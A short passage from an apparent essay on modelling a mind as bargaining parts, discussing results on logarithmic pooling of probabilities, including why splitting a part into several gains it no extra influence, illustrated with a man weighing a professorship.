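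This offers less hope for the master and the slave than it might seem. In the example, both parts already considered the professorship the most likely outcome, so they had little to settle. The result also compares joining the group with acting alone, where a part follows its own probabilities and so sometimes gets an outcome it dislikes. A master that could simply take high office would gain nothing by joining. Lee and colleagues also prove that the parts in some groups can't all gain, whatever weights they use.

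Two other results bear on how many parts a mind has. Splitting one part into several doesn't change the logarithmic pool if the new parts combine to give the old one and share its weight. This would prevent a master from gaining influence by presenting itself as four separate wants. However, a part may gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For instance, if the professorship brought the man high status but ruined his sleep, the master as a whole could gain from the bargain while its wish for health, counted as a separate party, lost.
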